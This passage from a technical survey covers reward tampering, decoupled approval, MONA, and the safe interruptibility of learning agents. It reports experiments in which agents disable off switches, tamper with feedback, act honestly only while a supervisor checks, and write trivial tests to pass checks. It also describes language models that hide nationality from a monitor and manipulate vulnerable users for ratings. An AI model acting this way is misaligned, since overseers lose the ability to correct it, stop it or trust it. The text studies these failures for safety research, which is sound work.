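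The agent can still plan many steps ahead, but its influence on users can affect its rewards in two ways. If the reward model rates whole conversations, including the user's side, the agent can raise its score by getting the user to sound pleased. And if the developers refit the reward model every month to ratings from the same users, the agent's influence on those users this month affects the rewards it gets next month.

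Developers can hardly avoid refitting, because a frozen model goes out of date and keeps its mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that as an agent trains against an imperfect reward model, its performance by the true standard first rises and then falls.

### Optimising the current reward function

If people can update a reward function while the agent is running, the agent may try to influence the updates. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a way to plan without this incentive. Let θₜ be the version of the reward function in use at time t, and R(sₜ; θₜ) the reward it gives to the situation sₜ. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

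R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

so it gains by replacing later versions with more generous ones. Under current-reward-function optimisation, it maximises

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

The agent evaluates the futures it predicts with its current reward function, so a plan gains no value from changing that function to one that gives higher rewards. Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

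Such an agent may still resist an update. In a grid world that Everitt and colleagues describe, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The best behaviour depends on the agent's objective:

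| Agent | What it does to the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and plans around changes | Avoids the user and both switches | Rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores changes | Walks past the user, who corrects it | Diamonds |

The agent in the second row foresees that a correction will make it stop collecting rocks, which its present reward function rewards. It can therefore still affect its score by changing the later reward function and, through that, its own later choices. Everitt and colleagues call this agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency, an agent's tendency to reverse its plans when its goal changes. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always follow its present reward function. This removes the last path from its action to its score through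 the updates, so the agent has no reason to walk around the user.

The TI-ignoring agent plans over the full horizon, but the future it plans for may not happen. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again after an update. A TI-considering agent avoids that waste and protects its reward function from accidental changes, but also from changes its designers want to make.

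The result for TI-ignoring agents assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read it and would cooperate only with an agent whose goals looked friendly, the agent would gain by editing the function.

An agent can also tamper with the information that the reward function receives. In a second grid world, the function counts the diamonds in the agent's camera image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The current reward function rewards these pictures as if they were real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the function to the agent's beliefs instead, since the agent can still keep track of the real diamonds after taping up pictures. But the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. The paper supports its designs with causal diagrams and small examples,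 and leaves practical training algorithms to later work.

### Rewards from a world without the agent

Some agents learn their reward function while acting on it, for instance by asking people questions. Armstrong and colleagues compare such an agent to a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. In their example, the reward is 10 for succeeding as a banker and 1 for succeeding as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high reward asks the mother. They call this learning process riggable because the child can choose what it learns by choosing which parent to ask.

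A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This condition still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each function still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

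A stronger condition rules this out. A learning process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment alone determines the reward function, and the history only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy and setting P(R | μ) to the probability that the process would have arrived at R if the agent had followed that policy. In the envelope example, the agent would maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a note of its own, but the note tells it nothing about that reward.

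Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where each step costs the agent 0.1. The father is one square away on one side and the mother two squares away on the other. A pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor lie next to the starting square. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct career is the one she would name. The table gives the best policy for each agent and its average reward by that standard:

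| What the agent knows at the start | Ordinary agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
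| Both would give the same answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward function changes only when she says it. For the same reason, it avoids asking in the second case. Until it hears an answer, its reward function is an even mixture of the two careers, so it values the money at half of 10.

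This method cuts the path from the agent's actions through people's answers to its reward function, without changing the horizon. However, it also stops people from freely changing the reward. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent, like the wristband robot with its policy counterfactual, may ignore a real update that people would not have made under the default policy.

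The agent also gains by learning sooner what people would have said, so it might interrogate them. As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its reward in a way it can't influence but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. If the process causes problems, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

### Decoupled approval

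A personal assistant that keeps asking its user for a satisfaction rating might learn to make the user easier to please. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give this example and propose to change which action each rating applies to. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and sends the other, called the query, to a supervisor, who rates how good it would be to take that action, including its long-term effects. Training then adjusts only the probability of the query:

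w ← w + η d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here w is the policy's parameters, η is the step size, k is the query, and d is the rating that reaches the agent. The last term is the direction to change w to make k more likely.

Suppose the assistant can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the user, which deserves 0. Flattery puts the user in such a good mood that they add 10 to any rating they give in that step. If the assistant does each half the time, the average ratings are:

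| Action under review | Rating of the action it took | Rating of an independent query |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Flatter | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Ordinary training gives flattery a 9-point advantage over work. Decoupled training gives work a 1-point advantage, the same as if the user were immune to flattery. Flattery still inflates the ratings, but equally for both queries.

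Uesato and colleagues prove this result for tampering that adds the same amount to every query. They think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions they call self-aggrandizing, which raise the rating only for queries about themselves. If flattery made the user overrate only flattery, its average rating would be 5 against 1 for work, and the assistant would learn to flatter. If the assistant flattered only 5% of the time, flattery's average rating would be 0.5, and work would still be rated higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work as long as the agent rarely tries such actions. This exception matters for preferences because an assistant that gives users a taste for its own habits raises the rating of those habits in particular.

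They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, so the agent can change its own score by pushing them. All the approval agents were myopic, meaning that training counted only the immediate rating (γ = 0). Each figure is an average over two training runs:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
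|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

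The two Q-learning rows use a version of the method that learns a value for each action, while policy gradient uses the update given above.

Myopic approval produced most of the improvement, before any decoupling. A myopic agent did not seek out the blocks, but it threw one if it came across it on the way to an apple. Decoupling also removed the path from an action to its own rating. With policy gradient, this reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had no reason to tamper. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, tampering undetected in 46% of episodes.

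The best decoupled agent lost little performance, scoring 13.7 against 14.8, but its ratings came from an ideal supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never takes, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps.

### Context swapping

Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that an agent ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrate this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

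| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers its reward on the next move by 1. An agent that maximises only immediate reward should therefore defect, and a simple learner with γ = 0 did. When Krueger and colleagues added an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, many learners came to cooperate. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5, so the outer process favours cooperation even though no individual learner takes future reward into account.

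Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed even without an outer process. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating on about 80–90% of moves. An agent that mostly repeats its previous move usually gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperation looks better than it is.

Context swapping is a remedy for both failures. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and all move to the next copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the cooperator gains no advantage over its rivals. In these tests, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learner, although cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

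Context swapping, the older remedy, gives an action's later reward to a different learner. The action can still change the environment, and each learner's objective stays the same. Swapping also requires many parallel environments that do not affect each other, and it failed to reduce drift in the simulated recommender.

### MONA's experiments with language models

MONA also counts only the current step's reward and an approval score. The approval is for the action the agent takes, unlike in decoupled approval, and it must not depend on the action's actual effects. *MONA* compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods use the same rewards in each environment, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action for later rewards.

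In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem, and another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct. Gemini then writes a program and earns a reward for each of its own tests that the program passes. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, followed by programs that did little more than pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers trained ten models with each method.

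In the second environment, Gemini rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewrite. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more harshly than the Welsh applicant's.

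When the researchers changed the nationalities on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change and was about as good as possible without the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality, so the penalty had not taught it to do this.

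The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box, as the designers intended.

MONA shortens the horizon, which cuts every path that leads to a reward through a later step, including useful paths whose value the approver does not recognise in advance. The paper's example of what could be lost is move 37 of AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and intended it for later systems whose plans people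 can no longer check.

The approval score can also reintroduce influence. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the approver's rating with the result of a frozen model's decision on the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hint at the nationality, and the frozen model used the hints. Because the second model was frozen, the agent could not coordinate with its future self, but its text could still influence the decision and therefore its score.

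The paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to predict how well they could finish the task themselves after the agent's action. Prediction markets and simulations allow the agent more freedom but are riskier. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the whole episode and scores the result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

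### Learned approval

Approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation of how useful each action was for the intended behaviour. Heath replaced this with an approver that learned from examples. Two classifiers estimate how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it is to belong to a hack, and the approval score is the difference between the two probabilities.

| Training | Runs that end in the hack | Runs that end in the intended behaviour |
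|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. The agent in the last row did not cheat, but it usually did not complete the task either. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task may also not have learned how to cheat at it, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. One of the classifiers also needs labelled examples of the hack, which is a limitation because MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognise the hack.

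### Training on users' feedback

Chatbot developers have an interest in training directly on user feedback, such as a thumbs up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

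This targeting follows from the objective, since manipulation raises the ratings of vulnerable users and treating the others well does not lower the model's reward. Targeting also makes the manipulation hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them.

The models may be learning more than how to exploit the quirks of one simulated user. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this from a different task, in which persuasion was the assigned goal. A small Llama model trained to persuade one listener model also became more persuasive to listener models from two other families. All the listeners were language models, so this does not show how well the skill would work on people.

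These results are a problem for every method that relies on ratings, because a reply can change a user's mind and earn a good rating within a single step. MONA does not prevent a single flattering answer, as its designers point out. Decoupled approval would have the user rate a reply that the chatbot did not act on, but the user has to read that reply to rate it, and reading it may be enough to persuade them. A frozen preference model cannot change during training, but if flattery worked on the people who supplied its ratings, the model will reward flattery. If developers took ratings from someone other than the user, the chatbot would no longer be rewarded for its effect on that user, but it could still be rewarded for misleading the rater.

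## How learning algorithms respond to being interrupted

The methods described so far change an agent's objective or the source of its feedback. Some learning algorithms leave an off switch alone without either change, because of how they update their estimates.

A supervisor interrupts an agent by replacing its chosen action with another, such as a stop command. If the agent is still learning, it learns from the interruptions too, and this can change what it prefers to do. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns this stays indoors, although its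 designers meant it to prefer the outdoor job.

### Four update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, use bootstrapping to train a critic Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate for the action that took place towards a target, and they differ in which action, a′, the target assumes in the next situation, s′. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two forms of Sarsa, which are identical until someone interrupts the agent:

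| Method | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the highest estimate for any action in s′ |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually executed in s′ |
| Whole-return maximisation | None; it compares whole policies by the returns they earn |

Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. The direct route takes two steps, one from the hall to the kitchen doorway and one into the kitchen. Half the time, a supervisor replaces the second step with a stop, which ends the episode without a reward. The robot can also take a detour that adds one step and disables the supervisor's switch.

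At the doorway, the critic has separate estimates for going in and for stopping. Going in always gives a reward of 1, so its estimate is 1. Stopping gives a reward of 0. The supervisor affects how often each action happens but not its value.

Q-learning uses the higher of the two estimates, so it assigns the direct route a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the detour a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Virtual Sarsa gives the same values once the robot has stopped exploring, because the robot's own policy at the doorway is to go in. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, which is to go in half the time and stop the other half, so its value for the direct route is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

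| Method | Direct route | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.81 | Leaves the switch alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | 0.9 | 0.81 | Leaves the switch alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.45 | 0.81 | Disables the switch |
| Whole-return maximisation | 0.45 | 0.81 | Disables the switch |

The Q-learning robot earns 0.45 on average, although it could earn 0.81. It leaves the switch alone because it estimates values as if nobody will stop it.

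This protection is as weak as that of the written formulas. With γ at 1, Q-learning would assign both routes a value of 1 and favor neither. If the robot could use parts from the switch to make better coffee worth 1.2, the detour would be worth about 0.97 and Q-learning would learn to take it.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a policy that designers temporarily impose on the agent, so that the agent appears to have chosen the behavior itself. Their scheme consists of a rule for when to interrupt, a policy for the agent to follow during the interruption, and a probability θ that the agent complies. θ is a property of the agent and does not depend on how often people try to interrupt it.

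An agent is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and any imposed policy, some schedule lets θ rise to 1 while the agent still learns to act as well as possible for a world without further interruptions. This is a learned version of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that ordinary Sarsa, the empirical form, is not. They fix this with Safe-Sarsa, the virtual form. They also prove a weaker, average version of the result for an idealised agent that no computer could run but that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

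θ has to start below 1 because a robot that always stops at the doorway never finds out what going in is worth. One of their schedules is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts steps and c is at most 1. With c at 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. That is a high price for a guarantee about learning, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster. The schedule covers the worst case, in which people try to interrupt the agent at every step, so a rarely interrupted agent may not need it.

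They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. A robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt extend these results to any change between the action an agent selects and the action that takes place. The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. They add a function

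P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes place in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Without any modification, this is simply π(a | s). The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. It can represent a supervisor, a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best if no actions were modified, regardless of how actions are actually modified. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores any modification of the current action. It may also have no stable solution. For example, if a supervisor intervenes only when the policy is certain to pick an action, that action can look best until the policy settles on it. Whole-return maximisation finds the policy that has the highest return under the modifications.

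An agent can respond to modifications in two ways. It can move to situations where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by disabling a switch, or it can change its own policy so that the supervisor does not object. Empirical Sarsa gives the agent an incentive to do only the first, while whole-return maximisation gives it an incentive to do both.

Langlois and Everitt show the difference in a small test of oversight. An agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy on the simulated task. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these numbers:

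| Method | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies are a form of whole-return maximisation that tries variations of a policy and keeps what scores well. They learned the most dangerous behaviour, being honest only when the supervisor checks. An agent that was honest in both tasks would average 1.8. For each method, all 100 training runs gave the same result. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low score, because its behaviour exposes the flaw in the reward.

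### Why on-policy and off-policy is the wrong distinction

Earlier work attributed these differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it follows, whereas an off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another. This explanation fitted both Q-learning, which is off-policy, and ordinary Sarsa, which is on-policy. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) relied on it when they tested larger agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

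Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It is on-policy, because it evaluates actions drawn from the agent's current policy, but it converges to the same values as Q-learning. The values an algorithm learns depend on whether its update target includes the supervisor's later interventions.

A small change to Q-learning can also let interruptions affect the values it learns. Many implementations add up the actual rewards of several steps before they use the critic's estimate. If the coffee robot uses two steps, its target for the direct route includes the reward at the doorway, which is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. The value of that route falls to 0.45, so the robot takes the detour. Leike and colleagues saw a similar effect in Rainbow, an agent that combines Q-learning with a neural network. They switched off its usual multi-step targets because, with three steps, it quickly learned to account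 for changes to its later actions.

### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues designed two small grid worlds in which the agent should respond in opposite ways to a modified action. In Off-Switch, the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50, and it loses 1 for each step. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, which makes its path longer. The designers want it to ignore the button.

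In Whisky-Gold, an agent heading for gold worth 50 can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking the whisky, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want it to avoid the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained all four kinds of agent in both worlds. They made the whisky world smaller and biased the drunken moves away from the gold, so that drinking would still hurt the agent's performance.

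| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method did what the designers wanted in both worlds. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the whisky as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold afterwards, and the corridor as though nobody could hold the agent there. An agent that cannot learn from a supervisor's interference also cannot learn from damage to itself, if both appear in its data as changed actions. On the off switch, some virtual Sarsa runs moved back and forth between the two behaviours during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

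Designers can get both behaviours by choosing how to record each modification. Suppose the drunken agent selects "right" but stumbles left. If the training data record its action as "left", Q-learning ignores the stumble. If they record that it chose "right" and ended up on the left, Q-learning treats the stumble as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current situation, not when it depends on the policy's behaviour elsewhere, as in the oversight test. Designers must also know in advance which modifications the agent should ignore.

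### Conditions for the guarantee

The same choice about which action to record can undo safe interruptibility. If the coffee robot's data record "go in" even when the supervisor stopped it from going in, the estimate for going in drops to 0.5. Q-learning then values the direct route at 0.45, so the robot disables the switch. In the Off-Switch environment, Rainbow ignored the button only after Leike and colleagues changed their code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one.

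The convergence proofs also require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Ordinary random exploration does not ensure this, because the supervisor can replace exploratory actions too. The proofs further assume a table with a separate entry for each situation and action. In a neural network, an update for one situation changes the estimates for others, so an interruption in one situation can lower the estimated value of continuing in another. The critic's errors are a separate problem.

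A further assumption is that the agent can observe whatever the supervisor bases the interruption on. Suppose the supervisor stops the robot whenever she sees a toddler behind the kitchen door, whom the robot cannot see. The robot then enters only when no toddler is there, so it estimates the value of entering from safe entries alone. It has no reason to disable the switch, but it overestimates how safe the kitchen is, which becomes a problem if the supervisor later leaves.

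### Several agents

Agents can also learn from one another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty for the short distance. Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road, although his override still works.

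In a system of several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility with one about the learning process. The new definition requires that the agents still explore everything, and that the next update not depend on how likely interruptions are, given the current estimates, situation and actions.

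Agents that learn a value for every combination of all the agents' actions meet this definition if they use Q-learning or a similar rule. If someone forces Adam's car to brake, Bob's car updates its estimate for a combination that includes braking. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every situation.

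When agents track only their own actions, interrupting one can distort what another learns. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random one time in ten, so it plays 0 in 5% of rounds. If a supervisor forces it to play 1 half the time, it plays 0 in only 2.5% of rounds. This halves the first agent's average reward for playing 0, even though nobody has interrupted the first agent.

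The remedy is to tell every agent when someone has interrupted any of them and to discard those steps. This does not distort the remaining data, provided the interruptions change only the agents' actions and do not depend on where those actions lead. But it leaves less data to learn from. If a supervisor interrupts each of ten agents independently in 10% of steps, only 35% of the steps remain. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions push agents into.

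### Policy gradients and language models

Developers first train language models to predict text. Many then train them further with reinforcement learning, mainly using policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. The simplest, REINFORCE, has the same form of update as decoupled approval, but it applies to the action the agent took and uses the return G that followed in place of the rating:

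w ← w + η G ∇ log π(a | s)

This rule does not replace the supervisor's intervention with the action the agent would have taken. In the coffee example, the return averages 0.45 after the agent chooses the direct route and 0.81 after it chooses the detour, so training favours the detour.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. In tests by Leike and colleagues, A2C, a policy-gradient agent with a critic, learned to press the button that disables its interruptions. However, REINFORCE, another policy-gradient method, does not always act as if it were maximising the whole return. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that tended to execute whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies exploited this tendency and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both forms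 of Sarsa ignored it and averaged −0.46, and REINFORCE did slightly worse, at −0.54. The REINFORCE formula is based on the assumption that the policy itself produced the executed actions, so modifying those actions can push its updates in the wrong direction.

One current remedy for this mismatch is to exclude interrupted steps from the policy's update. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated drones trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The training is meant to keep flight safe after the supervisor returns control, and the best design reduced collisions at that stage by 74% compared with a standard policy. The critic still learns from the returns of the executed actions. A coffee robot trained this way would still disable its switch, because its step in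 the hall is its own action and the critic would value the doorway at only 0.5.

When training language models, developers usually score a complete response and then raise or lower the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in it. An early token therefore gets credit or blame for whatever happens later, including an interruption. Developers routinely interrupt models to stop them from reasoning for too long. One method, ThinkPrune, cuts off any response longer than a limit and scores it 0. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that ThinkPrune's developers lowered the limit from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) reports that the model learned to write shorter responses because those that hit the limit usually contained no answer and scored 0.

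The developers wanted shorter responses, so learning to give them is not resistance to oversight. But the arithmetic is the same as with the coffee robot. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with long reasoning and 60% with short, and the limit cuts off half of the long responses. Long reasoning then succeeds 40% of the time and short reasoning 60%, so training favours short reasoning. If the model came across a way of avoiding the supervisor, training would favour it for the same reason.

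The training program can also cut the model's reasoning short and still let it answer, by inserting a phrase telling it that its time is up. The model can still earn the full reward, so it loses less by reaching the limit than if it received a score of 0. *SIRI* (2025) mentions both approaches. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) lists GLM-4.1V and Qwen3 as models trained with such interruptions, and its own experiments insert the phrase at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens.

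How much an agent loses when interrupted can determine whether it tolerates its overseer. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, used gradient methods to train small policies in a simulated world where a "mother" watches over a learner that can switch her off. The learner earned 6 for its own task and 3 for helping someone. When the mother responded to harmful actions by stopping the learner, it frequently switched her off in all five training runs. When she carried out the right action herself and let the learner continue, it almost never switched her off. But this learner had not learned to help, because the mother was doing it instead.

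Designers could also remove the loss from the training data, most simply by discarding every interrupted episode. This restores the direct route's value to 0.9, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias. The average over the remaining episodes is E[G | not-Press], the quantity that led the 2015 agent to build an arm that pressed its button after a losing coin toss. If a trained agent had such an arm, only wins would remain in its data.

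*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it completes the episode and continues to earn rewards. This changes the agent's experience but not the update rule, so it could also work with policy gradients, but it requires a simulation accurate enough to supply the right rewards. Without one, a designer could end the return at the interruption and add a critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. For the coffee robot at the doorway, the correct estimate is 1, and if the critic's estimate falls below 0.8, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

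## Indifference computed from a learned critic

Utility indifference requires the expected utility the agent would have received by continuing with its normal goal and the expected utility it will receive by shutting down. Nobody can write down either value for a real task, but a trained agent's critic could estimate both. The estimates would contain errors, and the effect of those errors depends on which values the agent compares.

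### What an error is worth

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not say how much an error in the compensation costs, but a short calculation gives the answer. Let V_N be the return that the agent would really collect by carrying on from the moment of a press, and V_S the return that it really collects by shutting down. The critic's estimates are V̂_N and V̂_S, so the compensation is V̂_N − V̂_S. Let e_N and e_S be the errors, estimate minus truth. After a press, the agent collects V_S plus the compensation. Without one, it collects V_N. The difference is

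(V_S + V̂_N − V̂_S) − V_N = e_N − e_S

Suppose carrying on is really worth 10 and shutting down 3, while the critic's estimates are 12 and 3. The compensation is then 9.

| How the agent values the outcomes | Without a press | After a press | Gain from a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the critic that set the compensation | 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 |
| By the returns it actually collects | 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 2 |

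An agent that plans with the same critic is indifferent by its own estimates, however inaccurate the critic is, because the same error appears on both sides of the comparison. An agent that learns from its actual returns gains 2 from every press. An action that raises the probability of a press by 0.4 therefore adds 0.8 to its expected return, and training favours that action if it lowers the rest of the return by less than 0.8.

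A planning agent has the same problem if its critic has changed since the compensation was set. If the estimate for carrying on has fallen from 12 to 11 but the training data still contain the old compensation of 9, a press looks better than carrying on by 1. Some critics never settle, as in the virtual Sarsa runs by Langlois and Everitt where the agent kept changing how it responded to the off switch.

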